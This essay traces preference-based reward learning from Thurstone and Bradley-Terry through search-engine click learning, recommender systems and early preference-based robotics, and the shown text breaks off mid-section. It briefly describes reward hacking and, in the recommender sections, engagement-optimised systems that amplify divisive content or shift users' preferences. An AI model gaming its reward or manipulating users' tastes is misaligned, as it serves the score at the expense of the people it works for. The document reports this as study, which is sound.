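# How preference-based reward learning changed as it moved between research communities

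## What is preference-based reward learning, and what does it assume about people?

Preference-based reward learning is a way of giving a computer system a goal that nobody has written down. People compare two options, such as two web pages, two robot movements or two written answers, and say which is better. A program then looks for a numerical score that would explain those choices, and engineers train or tune a system to maximize that score. Most people who know the method know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its parts are much older. A psychologist worked out how to turn comparisons into a scale in the 1920s, two statisticians published the formula used today in 1952, and a control engineer asked in 1964 how to infer a controller's goal from its behaviour.

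Researchers learn rewards from preferences because many goals are hard to write as formulas. In chess, a program can get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody has a formula like that for scrambling an egg, an example they take from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Yet most people could compare two attempts and pick the better one.

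### From choices to behaviour in three steps

Preference-based reward learning starts with collecting comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this process for language models. Workers read a prompt and several answers to it, generally with detailed instructions about which qualities to favour. Some developers ask them to choose between two answers, and others ask them to rank a larger group. In both cases, developers often split the results into pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. These pairs don't record how strongly the worker preferred the chosen answer.

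Next comes fitting a score. Write r_A for the score of option A and r_B for the score of option B. The Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 0.73. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling the original scores to 4 and 2 raises it to 0.88. So the zero of the scale is arbitrary, but the size of the gap represents how consistently people choose one option over the other.

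To find the scores, a program minimises a loss, a number that is large when the scores make the observed choice look unlikely:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. (Lambert and colleagues print the formula with the sign of the difference reversed, so minimising their version would push the chosen answer's score down.) Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 pick A. The average loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.58 if A scores one point higher and 0.67 if A scores two points higher. The best fit is a gap of almost exactly one point, which predicts that 73 per cent of people pick A. If all 100 people pick A, there is no best fit, because widening the gap always lowers the loss further.

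In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analyses a real taste test of four versions of one product. Bradley and Terry wrote their model with a positive "worth" for each item, so that A's chance of beating B is A's worth divided by the sum of their worths. The score r is the logarithm of the worth. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model gives about 116. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2. The fitted worths, 0.23 for version 3 and 0.14 for version 4, imply that version 3 would win about 62 per cent of the time.

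Reward models are built largely to fill gaps like that one. In Bradley's table, each product has its own number. A modern reward model is usually a neural network that computes the score from the option's content, so it can also score answers or movements that no person has seen.

The last step is to train a system to earn high scores. For a chatbot, developers let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rule a system uses to choose what to do, in this case which words to write, is called its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that fitting the reward model separately from this training lets researchers use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and test it by itself before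 anything depends on it.

The fitted score reflects that people picked A 73 times in 100, but a policy that only maximises this score will produce A every time. The policy will also optimise for any errors in the score, so it can score well while failing to do what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Six assumptions about people

Preference-based reward learning makes assumptions about the people who give the judgments. Six of these assumptions recur in every community that has used the method, though not always all six together.

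| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| One score lies behind the choices | A diner prefers fish to beef, beef to pasta, and pasta to fish |
| Errors follow one random pattern | A judge is reliable on short answers and guesses on long ones |
| The score of a sequence is the sum over its steps | A viewer judges a robot's movement mostly by how it ends |
| The judge sees what matters | An answer contains a falsehood that the judge has no means of checking |
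| Preferences stay fixed | A judge's taste shifts in the course of a day's labelling |
| Researchers can pool different people's judgements | Half the judges want brief answers and half want long ones |

Economists usually justify the single score with a theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If a person's preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of the rules forbids circular preferences like the diner's. Lambert and colleagues describe the theorem as the designer's justification for building a reward function from preferences, but it applies to only one individual at a time.

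Psychologists arrived at the single score in a different way. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression somewhere on a scale, and that the impression varies from one look to the next around a most common value. A person who compares two specimens reports whichever impression is higher at that moment. The answer is nearly always the same when the specimens are far apart on the scale, but it flips back and forth when they are close. The rate of inconsistency therefore shows how far apart they are, which makes measurement possible. Thurstone did not claim to have found anything in the brain, and he called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

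Thurstone also acknowledged that "the more assumptions we care to make, the simpler will be the observation equations." In his full version, every specimen has its own amount of variation, and the two impressions in a comparison may influence each other. This leaves so many unknowns that the problem can't be solved with fewer than five specimens. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that every specimen has the same amount of variation, and Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

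The Bradley-Terry model is also one of the simpler models. It replaces Thurstone's bell curve with the slightly different logistic curve, but still uses one curve for every pair. Bradley recalls that he became interested in the problem through sensory testing, where people judge taste, smell or colour and tire quickly if they face many samples at once. He found that the logistic formula and Case V give very similar results in practice, and cites a comparison on typewriter carbon papers. He says he prefers the logistic formula mainly because more extensions of it exist.

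In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce gave a more principled argument for the same formula. His choice axiom says that if people choose A twice as often as B when offered only those two, they will still choose A twice as often as B when C, D and E are also available (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). Applied to pairs, the axiom gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. It is a strong condition. For example, if people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the odds multiply, so they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time. Luce expected the axiom to hold for simple decisions. For complex ones, in which people first narrow the options and then choose, he thought the result would probably depend on how they had narrowed them.

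### Sequences, and goals read off behaviour

Handwriting specimens come one at a time. A robot's movement is a long string of situations and actions, which researchers call a trajectory, and here the idea that the score of a sequence is the sum over its steps comes in. It comes from dynamic programming, the mathematics of multi-step decisions that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Rawat and Rust give the standard form. A decision-maker in situation s takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a), moves to a new situation, and tries to make this total as large as possible on average:

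r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The number β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum is convenient because it lets a program work out the value of a long plan one step at a time.

The Bradley-Terry model can compare clips by their total rewards. If one clip earns 0.5, 0.5 and 1 over three steps while another earns 1, 0 and 0, their totals without a discount are 2 and 1, so the model gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of winning, as before. Without the discount, the order of the steps makes no difference. Adding a positive constant to every step's reward doesn't change the probabilities if the clips are equally long, but favours the longer clip if they are not. Developers of language models mostly avoid these questions because, as Lambert and colleagues explain, they treat the whole answer as a single action and give it one reward.

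By the 1960s, control engineers were asking where the reward at each step should come from, though they spoke of minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward. They usually started from a cost and derived a control law, the rule that turns measurements into actions. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, studied the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is the best possible. He analysed it completely for a narrow class of systems, with linear behaviour, quadratic costs, constant coefficients, a single control variable and a state that the engineer can measure in full.

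*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, explains why inverse optimal control would be useful. It observed that designers had no good way to choose a cost function. They tried one, looked at how the system behaved, and changed the function until the behaviour seemed good. The real criterion was the designer's judgement, and the formula was adjusted to fit it. This is similar to preference-based tuning, but without the statistics.

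Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply Kalman's idea to people. They asked what measure a trained human operator optimises when steering a vehicle or tracking a target, assuming the operator performs optimally. They ran the calculation on published mathematical models of human operators and got inconclusive results, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. They also raised two problems that remain. Without restrictions on the cost function, any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function. They also thought a single number was a poor way to express performance, even in quite simple systems.

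Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding problem inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They immediately met the first of the NASA report's difficulties, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger application, in which Google researchers fitted a version of the method to 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers like.

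Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone to demonstrate the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that comparisons can be a better source than demonstrations because good demonstrations are not always available, a system that learns from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. A comparison only requires the judge to recognise the better of two attempts.

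### What judges see, how they change and where they disagree

Kalman's analysis states the assumption that the judge sees what matters as a technical condition that the controller has access to every variable describing the machine's state. Thurstone and Bradley hardly needed to state such an assumption. Their judges lifted the weight or tasted the meat, and the sensation itself was under study, so nothing relevant could be hidden. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour suppose, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the person sees more than the researcher does, and that choices look random only because the researcher lacks some of the person's information. Someone who watches a few seconds of a robot's movement, or reads a confident answer on an unfamiliar subject, sees less of what matters than the judge in any of these cases.

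The same mathematics assumes fixed preferences. Kalman's coefficients are constant, and the reward r(s, a) depends on the situation and the action but not on time. Thurstone's experiments required an observer's scale to stay steady while it was being measured. He wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law ideally applies to one observer who judges every possible pair several hundred times, and the results mean little if the observer's scale shifts during those judgements. He recognised that a judge in a generous mood may rate both specimens a little higher than usual, and that a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse, but he treated both effects as negligible in his simpler cases. Lambert argues in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that reinforcement learning inherited the expectation of stable rewards from control problems,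 where it was reasonable, but that people's preferences drift, for instance while they label many examples in a row.

The assumption that different people's judgements can be pooled has the weakest foundation of the six. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the first case of Thurstone's law both concern one person. Thurstone extended his law to groups in Case II, but acknowledged that this required a further assumption, which he called safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. As he recounts in *The Measurement of Value*, he later applied the law to social values, including the relative seriousness of offences, where a split group is easier to imagine than it is with judgements of weight.

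Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which pooling judges' choices hides their disagreement. Two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three different diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the roast from diet 1 in only one of the ten comparisons that included it, while the second chose it in seven of ten. Together, they chose diets 1, 2 and 3 in 8, 12 and 10 of 20 comparisons. From these totals alone, diet hardly seems to matter, as the test statistic for a difference is 1.07, far from significant. Analysing the judges separately gives 9.58, just past the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is higher for this test because it has more degrees of freedom. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would favour diet 2, although the second judge liked diet 1 best. The 1952 paper, which gave the model its name, included a test for this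 kind of disagreement.

### Five communities, and how to tell that an idea has moved

Five communities have taken up the method. Builders of search engines and recommender systems infer comparisons from implicit feedback such as clicks, because they have millions of users and can question very few of them. Robotics researchers ask people to compare trajectories when the right movement is hard to specify or demonstrate. Control engineers use comparisons to tune controllers that must also stay within stated limits. They usually use "safety" to mean preventing physical damage and injury. AI safety researchers want to make systems pursue what people want, which they call alignment. Developers of language models use the method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people prefer.

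These groups also differ in how they treat objectives. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture", whose members try to estimate objectives from data, with a "control culture", whose members take the objective as given and work out how to achieve it. Preference-based reward learning needs the first culture's skills to fit the score and the second's to optimise against it. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the longer history as a move from costs to rewards to preferences. Engineers write a cost themselves, a reward comes from a game or an environment, and a preference is estimated from past data, so each stage leaves more room for error.

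Citations are the most common evidence that the method passed from one of these communities to another. Shared authors are often better evidence, since people carry their knowledge with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper on aligning robots' values with people's, provides both. Its abstract contrasts the proposal with classical inverse reinforcement learning, and Stuart Russell is an author of both this paper and the one from 2000. Reused code is also strong evidence, because two groups rarely write the same program independently. Researchers' own accounts of where they got an idea can be decisive, though people forget and may simplify what happened.

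When two groups of researchers use the same formula, that doesn't by itself show that one took it from the other. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford proposed it independently in 1957. By Rawat and Rust's account, economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers also started separately and arrived at closely related equations, both with logistic choice probabilities. Riad Akrour and colleagues and Weiwei Cheng and colleagues both introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and Kaufmann and colleagues count the two efforts as independent.

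A missing citation does not prove that authors did not know a work. Authors run short of space, cite a textbook in place of the original, or pick up an idea in conversation. They may also know the work under another name. Christiano and colleagues called their 2017 method preference-based reinforcement learning, yet later authors cite the paper as a founding work of RLHF, so a search for either term alone will miss some relevant papers. Lambert and colleagues remark that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related, but they attribute this mainly to the engineering route by which RLHF came to work reliably.

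Two statisticians derived the Bradley-Terry model from the same kind of optimisation, one in 1986 and the other in 1988. Hamilton and colleagues say cautiously that the later author "seems to have been unaware" of the earlier one. A missing citation matters more when the later authors present as new something the earlier work already contains, but even then honest rediscovery is possible, as it was for Bradley and Terry.

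## How did search engines and recommender systems learn from clicks?

Bradley's tasters knew that they were comparing two samples, but people using a search engine only want an answer, and few will stop to rate the results. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University argued that they don't need to. A search engine can log every query, the ranking it returned and the links the person clicked. It can do this for millions of queries a day at almost no cost, but it is difficult to work out what a click means.

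### Why a click is a poor rating but a usable comparison

A click depends on which links the user sees, so Joachims rejected treating it as a simple vote for the page. His evidence came from an earlier search engine at Carnegie Mellon University, whose builders had tried three ranking methods. People who judged the rankings found substantial differences in quality, but the average position of a clicked link over about 1,400 queries was nearly the same for all three methods: 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. People seem to scan the first ten or so links and click the most promising, so even a bad list gets clicks, while the best page gets none if it is ranked 10,000th.

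Joachims therefore read clicks as comparisons. Suppose someone clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If they read down the list from the top, they saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking link 3, so link 3 probably looked better than link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 looked better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The three clicks yield five comparisons, none of which involves link 1, because it had no links above it to skip.

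To learn from these comparisons, Joachims described each result by features, such as its position in other search engines and how closely its title matched the query, and scored it by a weighted sum of them. His program for choosing the weights, the Ranking SVM, keeps the weights small while also trying to reduce this penalty, summed over all the comparisons:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (r_clicked − r_skipped))

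The Ranking SVM's penalty, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the gap between two scores. It reaches zero once the clicked result leads by one point. At that gap the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.31, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The Ranking SVM therefore ranks results but doesn't give the probability that a person will choose one over another.

Every comparison extracted by this rule favours a lower link over a higher one, so a program could satisfy all of them by reversing every list. Joachims therefore added 50 more comparisons for each clicked link, each ranking that link above one drawn at random from the candidates. Users had not made these judgements, but he expected most of them to be true, and they kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones.

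Joachims tested the method with about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. They used a search engine called Striver, which combined results from Google and four rivals. After 260 queries with at least one click, Joachims trained a new ranking and compared it with Google's by mixing the two in one list. Users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. They clicked equally many of each on another 27 and nothing on 19. The difference is statistically significant, though it comes from one small group with similar interests. The learned ranking favoured, for example, pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers.

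### What people look at before they click

Joachims's rule works only if people have seen the links they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking the eyes of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Usable recordings came from 29 students in one phase and 16 in another. Before clicking the third link, students had looked at the second link 83 per cent of the time and the first 74 per cent. The assumption is mostly right, but students never looked at a fair number of the links they skipped.

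Students looked at the top two results about equally often, yet they clicked the first far more. To test whether the first result was simply better, Joachims and colleagues secretly altered Google's results for some students, either swapping the top two or reversing the whole page, and had separate judges order the results by relevance. In Google's original order, students who clicked just one of the top two chose the first in 19 of 20 cases when the judges preferred it, and in 5 of 7 cases when the judges preferred the second. After the swap, students chose the second result in only 7 of the 17 cases where it was better. The counts are small, but they show fairly clearly that students favored the first result even when it was less relevant. The researchers called this trust bias, since students seemed to trust Google's order. It is one source of what researchers now call position bias, the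 tendency of higher links to attract clicks regardless of their relevance.

Clicks also depend on the other results shown. On reversed pages, students clicked less relevant results. The results they clicked near the top had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.67 on the other pages.

The comparisons were much more reliable than the raw clicks. In the first phase, comparisons inferred from skipped links matched a judge's preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Swapping results or reversing their order did not significantly change how often the comparisons matched. These judges had seen only the short summaries on the results page. When judges assessed the full pages instead, the comparisons matched their preferences 78.2 per cent of the time, while judges agreed with each other 86.4 per cent of the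 time.

Some other plausible rules failed. One was that later clicks land on better results than earlier ones. It agreed with the judges 67 per cent of the time in the first phase, and 29 per cent on the few cases from reversed pages. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) later found that comparisons are also reliable across a chain of searches in which someone keeps rewording a query. Google partly funded that work, and Laura Granka, who was at Stanford University in 2005, had joined the company by then.

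### Interleaving

Skipped links can be used to compare individual pages, but engineers more often want to know which of two ranking methods is better. They can test this with interleaving, which merges the two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on results from each.

One common version, team draft, works the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first, and each ranking adds its highest page not yet on the list. Suppose ranking A lists pages p, q, r, s and ranking B lists q, t, p, u. If A goes first in the first round, it adds p and B adds q. If B goes first in the second round, it adds t and A adds r. The user sees p, q, t, r, with no sign of which ranking supplied which page. If the user clicks q and t, B gets two credits and A gets none, so B wins the query. The coin toss gives both rankings an equal chance at the top place, so position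 bias cancels out over many queries.

Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested interleaving in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008). They compared the normal search ranking of an online archive of scientific papers with versions they had deliberately made worse, so they knew the right order in advance. They also tried eight absolute measures, including the number of clicks and the share of searches that people abandoned. None reliably recovered the right order with the amount of data they had, but interleaving did. They adapted their paired experimental design, but not the formula, from sensory analysis, the field in which Bradley worked, and they acknowledged the debt.

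Interleaving removes the effect of position on clicks, but not other influences. Hofmann, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval from User Interactions*, report that how a caption presents a result can change which ranking wins. They also developed a version of interleaving that randomizes the order of the pages as well as the order of the picks, so any merged list is possible. Because they know the probability of each list, they can reuse old clicks to compare rankings that no user has seen. Reusing clicks made learning up to a thousand times faster in simulations.

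### Dueling bandits

Someone still has to choose which two rankings to compare next, and every comparison may show a real person a bad list. Yue and Joachims (2009) treated this choice as a learning problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler looks for the best machine by playing them and seeing what each one pays. In the dueling version, the gambler sees only which of two machines did better, not the payouts.

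Yue and Joachims measure the cost of learning by its regret. Let w* be the best ranking, which nobody can identify at the start, and let w_t and w′_t be the two rankings that meet in round t. The regret is the sum, over all rounds, of

[P(w* over w_t) − ½] + [P(w* over w′_t) − ½]

If 60 per cent of users would prefer the best ranking to one of the two shown and 73 per cent would prefer it to the other, the round adds 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.33 to the regret, because only the share above one half counts. A round that compares the best ranking with itself adds nothing. Regret therefore grows whenever the system, while learning, shows a ranking that most users would like less than the best one.

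Each ranking has a hidden value, and an S-shaped curve converts the difference between two values into a probability. If the curve is logistic, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm tries a small random change to its current weights and moves a little in that direction if the changed version wins. Yue and Joachims proved that if the hidden value has a single peak and is reasonably smooth, expected regret after T rounds grows no faster than T to the power ¾. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

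Their experiments simulated choices instead of collecting them from people. In the most realistic one, they took 1,000 queries from a Microsoft dataset and had a program choose between rankings at random, with odds that depended on relevance labels. They called this a reasonable first step towards real users, whose values a designer would not know. Researchers in other communities later relied on similar simulated teachers.

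In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case in which an engineer has K ready-made rankings, such as the options in a company's internal search tool. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result needs stronger assumptions about people. The rankings must have one true order, and the chance that one beats another must never change. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A must beat C between 70 and 80 per cent of the time; the Bradley-Terry model gives 78 per cent. Yue and colleagues mention the taste of food as another application, and control engineers later used dueling bandits to fit exoskeletons to their wearers.

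### Treating whatever people did not choose as rejected

An online shop knows what each customer bought but not which other items they rejected. A customer may dislike an unbought item, or may buy it next week. Programmers usually marked purchases as 1 and all other items as 0, then trained a model to predict those numbers. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that a model fitting this data perfectly would give every unbought item a score of 0, so it could not rank the items it was supposed to recommend.

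In 2009 they first presented their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which assumes that customers prefer every item they have bought to every item they have not. Someone who has bought 3 of a shop's 1,000 items supplies 3 × 997 = 2,991 comparisons. The method does not compare two items that the customer bought, or two that the customer did not buy.

Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) uses the Bradley-Terry model with a separate set of scores for each user. In one version, the program gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results to get the user's score for the item. Training repeatedly picks a random user, an item they bought and one they didn't, and adjusts the numbers to raise the first item's score relative to the second's. Apart from a penalty on large numbers, the loss is the same one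 chatbot developers now use to fit reward models. Recommender researchers were using it eight years before Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper.

BPR relaxes the usual assumption that everyone has the same preferences. It ranks items separately for each customer, although customers share the numbers that describe the items. But it stretches the assumption that choices reveal preferences. Joachims had tried to count a link as rejected only if the user had probably seen it, whereas BPR treats a film the customer has never heard of as less preferred than any film they have watched. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unchosen items are a mixture of real dislikes and missing data, but they found that BPR still ranked items better than the standard ways of training the same models. On a site where the recommender decides much of what people see, though, its past suggestions help determine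 which items later count as rejected.

### What counted as good for the user

These researchers all used clicks as evidence of what users wanted, not as the goal itself. Yue and Joachims give the goal as "user utility", and they used clicks because they distrusted ratings from paid judges, who don't know who is searching or why. In 2005, Joachims and colleagues checked clicks against people's explicit judgements, so they had a standard of success other than clicks. Hofmann and colleagues wrote that clicks and similar behaviour "are at most noisy indicators that may correlate with preference."

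All this work, however, treats the gap between clicks and preferences as measurement error. It assumes that users want something and that better statistics can recover it from clicks, which measure it poorly. Yue and colleagues wrote that user behaviour can often be modelled as maximising payoff. That is reasonable for someone looking up the date of New York's primary election, one of the questions in the eye-tracking study, but it is a bigger assumption for someone scrolling through a feed late at night. Joachims had already suggested in 2002 that a program could learn his taste in television from his channel surfing, which would extend the method from factual searches to entertainment.

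There is still a good case for behavioural data. Most people won't fill in surveys, and those who do may be unusual. Clicks come from the users themselves as they use the system, and they are plentiful enough to make up for a good deal of noise. If each comparison in the eye-tracking study agreed with a judge 80.8 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of three comparisons would agree with the judge about 90 per cent of the time, as often as a second judge did. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because more clicks average out one person's slip but not an error that most users share, such as trusting whatever comes first or opening whatever makes them angry.

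In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found this kind of shared error on Twitter. Their preregistered study compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, which favours posts that users are likely to respond to, with tweets in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, but a designer who looked only at engagement would have counted those tweets as a success.

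Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have increased content that reinforced what users already believed. They recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences. Chatbot developers later met a similar problem when they began training on users' ratings.

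### Systems that change the preferences they measure

A recommender can change what people like, whereas researchers who infer preferences from surveys or clicks assume that those preferences are settled. Hofmann and colleagues described search as a reinforcement learning problem, but they treated each query as independent of the next, so training did not reward their systems for changing what users liked. If a recommender is instead trained to maximise a person's clicks over a whole year, and people with narrow, predictable tastes click more, the training rewards suggestions that narrow that person's tastes.

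Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model of users on past behaviour and used it to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone deployed it. They then penalised changes outside a range of "safe shifts", such as those that would have happened without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but they don't measure how strongly any real platform changes its users. Deciding which shifts are safe is also a moral judgement, since people's tastes are always changing under some influence.

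This concern came largely from alignment researchers. Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Dragan also co-wrote the Twitter study. In *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), Jonathan Stray and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, explicitly connected recommenders to alignment research. They described how companies had adjusted recommenders for values such as well-being and diversity, usually one problem at a time and seldom with users' involvement, and they looked to alignment research for ways to learn such values from the people affected. Stray's later survey, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), drew on a much wider group, including recommender specialists and social scientists.

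Search researchers had raised several related concerns themselves. Joachims noted in 2002 that a system gets feedback only on the links it shows, and asked whether one person could distort a ranking by repeatedly clicking the same links. He also asked how large a group of users could be before their tastes differed too much to pool. At about the same time, search researchers were testing whether users' behaviour reflected their satisfaction. According to Joachims and colleagues, a 2003 study found that clicks and time spent with a search engine indicated satisfaction, while a 2004 study found that reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant. Alignment researchers added the possibility that a system could raise its score by changing the user, which no correction for position or noise would detect.

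## Why did robotics researchers start asking people to compare behaviours?

Robotics researchers started asking people to compare behaviours because, for some tasks, people could neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour, the two usual ways of giving a robot a goal. Every comparison takes up somebody's time, and a robotics laboratory may have only one expert and a slow robot. A search company, by contrast, learns from millions of people who don't notice they are giving feedback.

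Swarm robotics, in which many simple robots work together, motivated *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). A follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), explains that the designer of a swarm knows what the whole group should do, but not what reward each robot should get. An expert can't demonstrate the right behaviour for a single robot either, and swarm simulators are too slow and inaccurate to use in searching for it. But someone who watches the robots can usually say whether the latest attempt was better than the previous best.

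A German group that started at the same time had a different complaint, that numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues make this argument in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), the full version of the 2011 paper by Weiwei Cheng and colleagues. In robot football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Chess commentators have the same difficulty, and mark moves as good, dubious or blunders without saying how many games each would win or lose.

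### Putting a number on a patient's death

Their most striking example was a chemotherapy simulation, built by other researchers, in which a program chooses a dose each month. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and either a large tumour or high toxicity can kill the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one number that combines these outcomes. The simulation's designers had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, which they admitted strongly influenced the results. They set the reward for a patient's death at −60.

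Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) give a version of the formula in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*. Each month, the program earns 5 points if toxicity rises by less than half a unit and loses 5 if it rises by more. It earns or loses 5 points for the tumour's growth in the same way, and earns another 15 if the tumour has gone. In the last month of a treatment with steady toxicity, the program therefore gets 0 points if the tumour grows fast and 10 if it doesn't. Since a death loses 60 points, a dose that stops the fast growth would be worth giving even at nearly a one-in-seven risk of death (6/7 × 10 = 1/7 × 60), which probably nobody intended.

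Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the formula with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better. If the patient survives both, one is better only if its worst toxicity and its final tumour size are both at least as low as the other's. Otherwise the rule gives no answer. This drops the assumption that one score lies behind every choice. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent two options as incomparable, and can only give each an equal chance of being preferred.

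The program trained on these comparisons had a lower death rate on 200 new simulated patients than any fixed dose or random dosing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, including Cheng and Hüllermeier, later ran a version of the simulation in which more patients live. The two preference-based methods earned no more numerical reward than fixed or random doses, but they kept more patients alive than every other method, including two trained on the reward itself. The researchers took this as a sign that the reward did not express the real objective. The result follows partly from the comparison rule, which puts survival first, but it does show that the −60 penalty for death was too small to give survival the same priority. The program, not a doctor, made the comparisons by applying the rule to simulated patients.

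The 2014 paper also allowed for circular preferences. One treatment policy beats another if it produces the better outcome more often than the reverse, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Busa-Fekete and colleagues handled these cycles with a method from voting theory, ranking each policy by how many rivals it beats.

### Scoring whole behaviours or ranking single actions

The French and German groups published in the same conference proceedings in 2011, but they built quite different systems.

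Akrour and colleagues learn a score for complete runs of the robot. The robot carries out a policy, the expert says whether the run beats the best one so far, and the program refits the score and searches for a policy that should do better. In their experiments, the policy was a small neural network with 37 or 397 parameters. They could not fit the score to these parameters, because a tiny change in one of them can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards.

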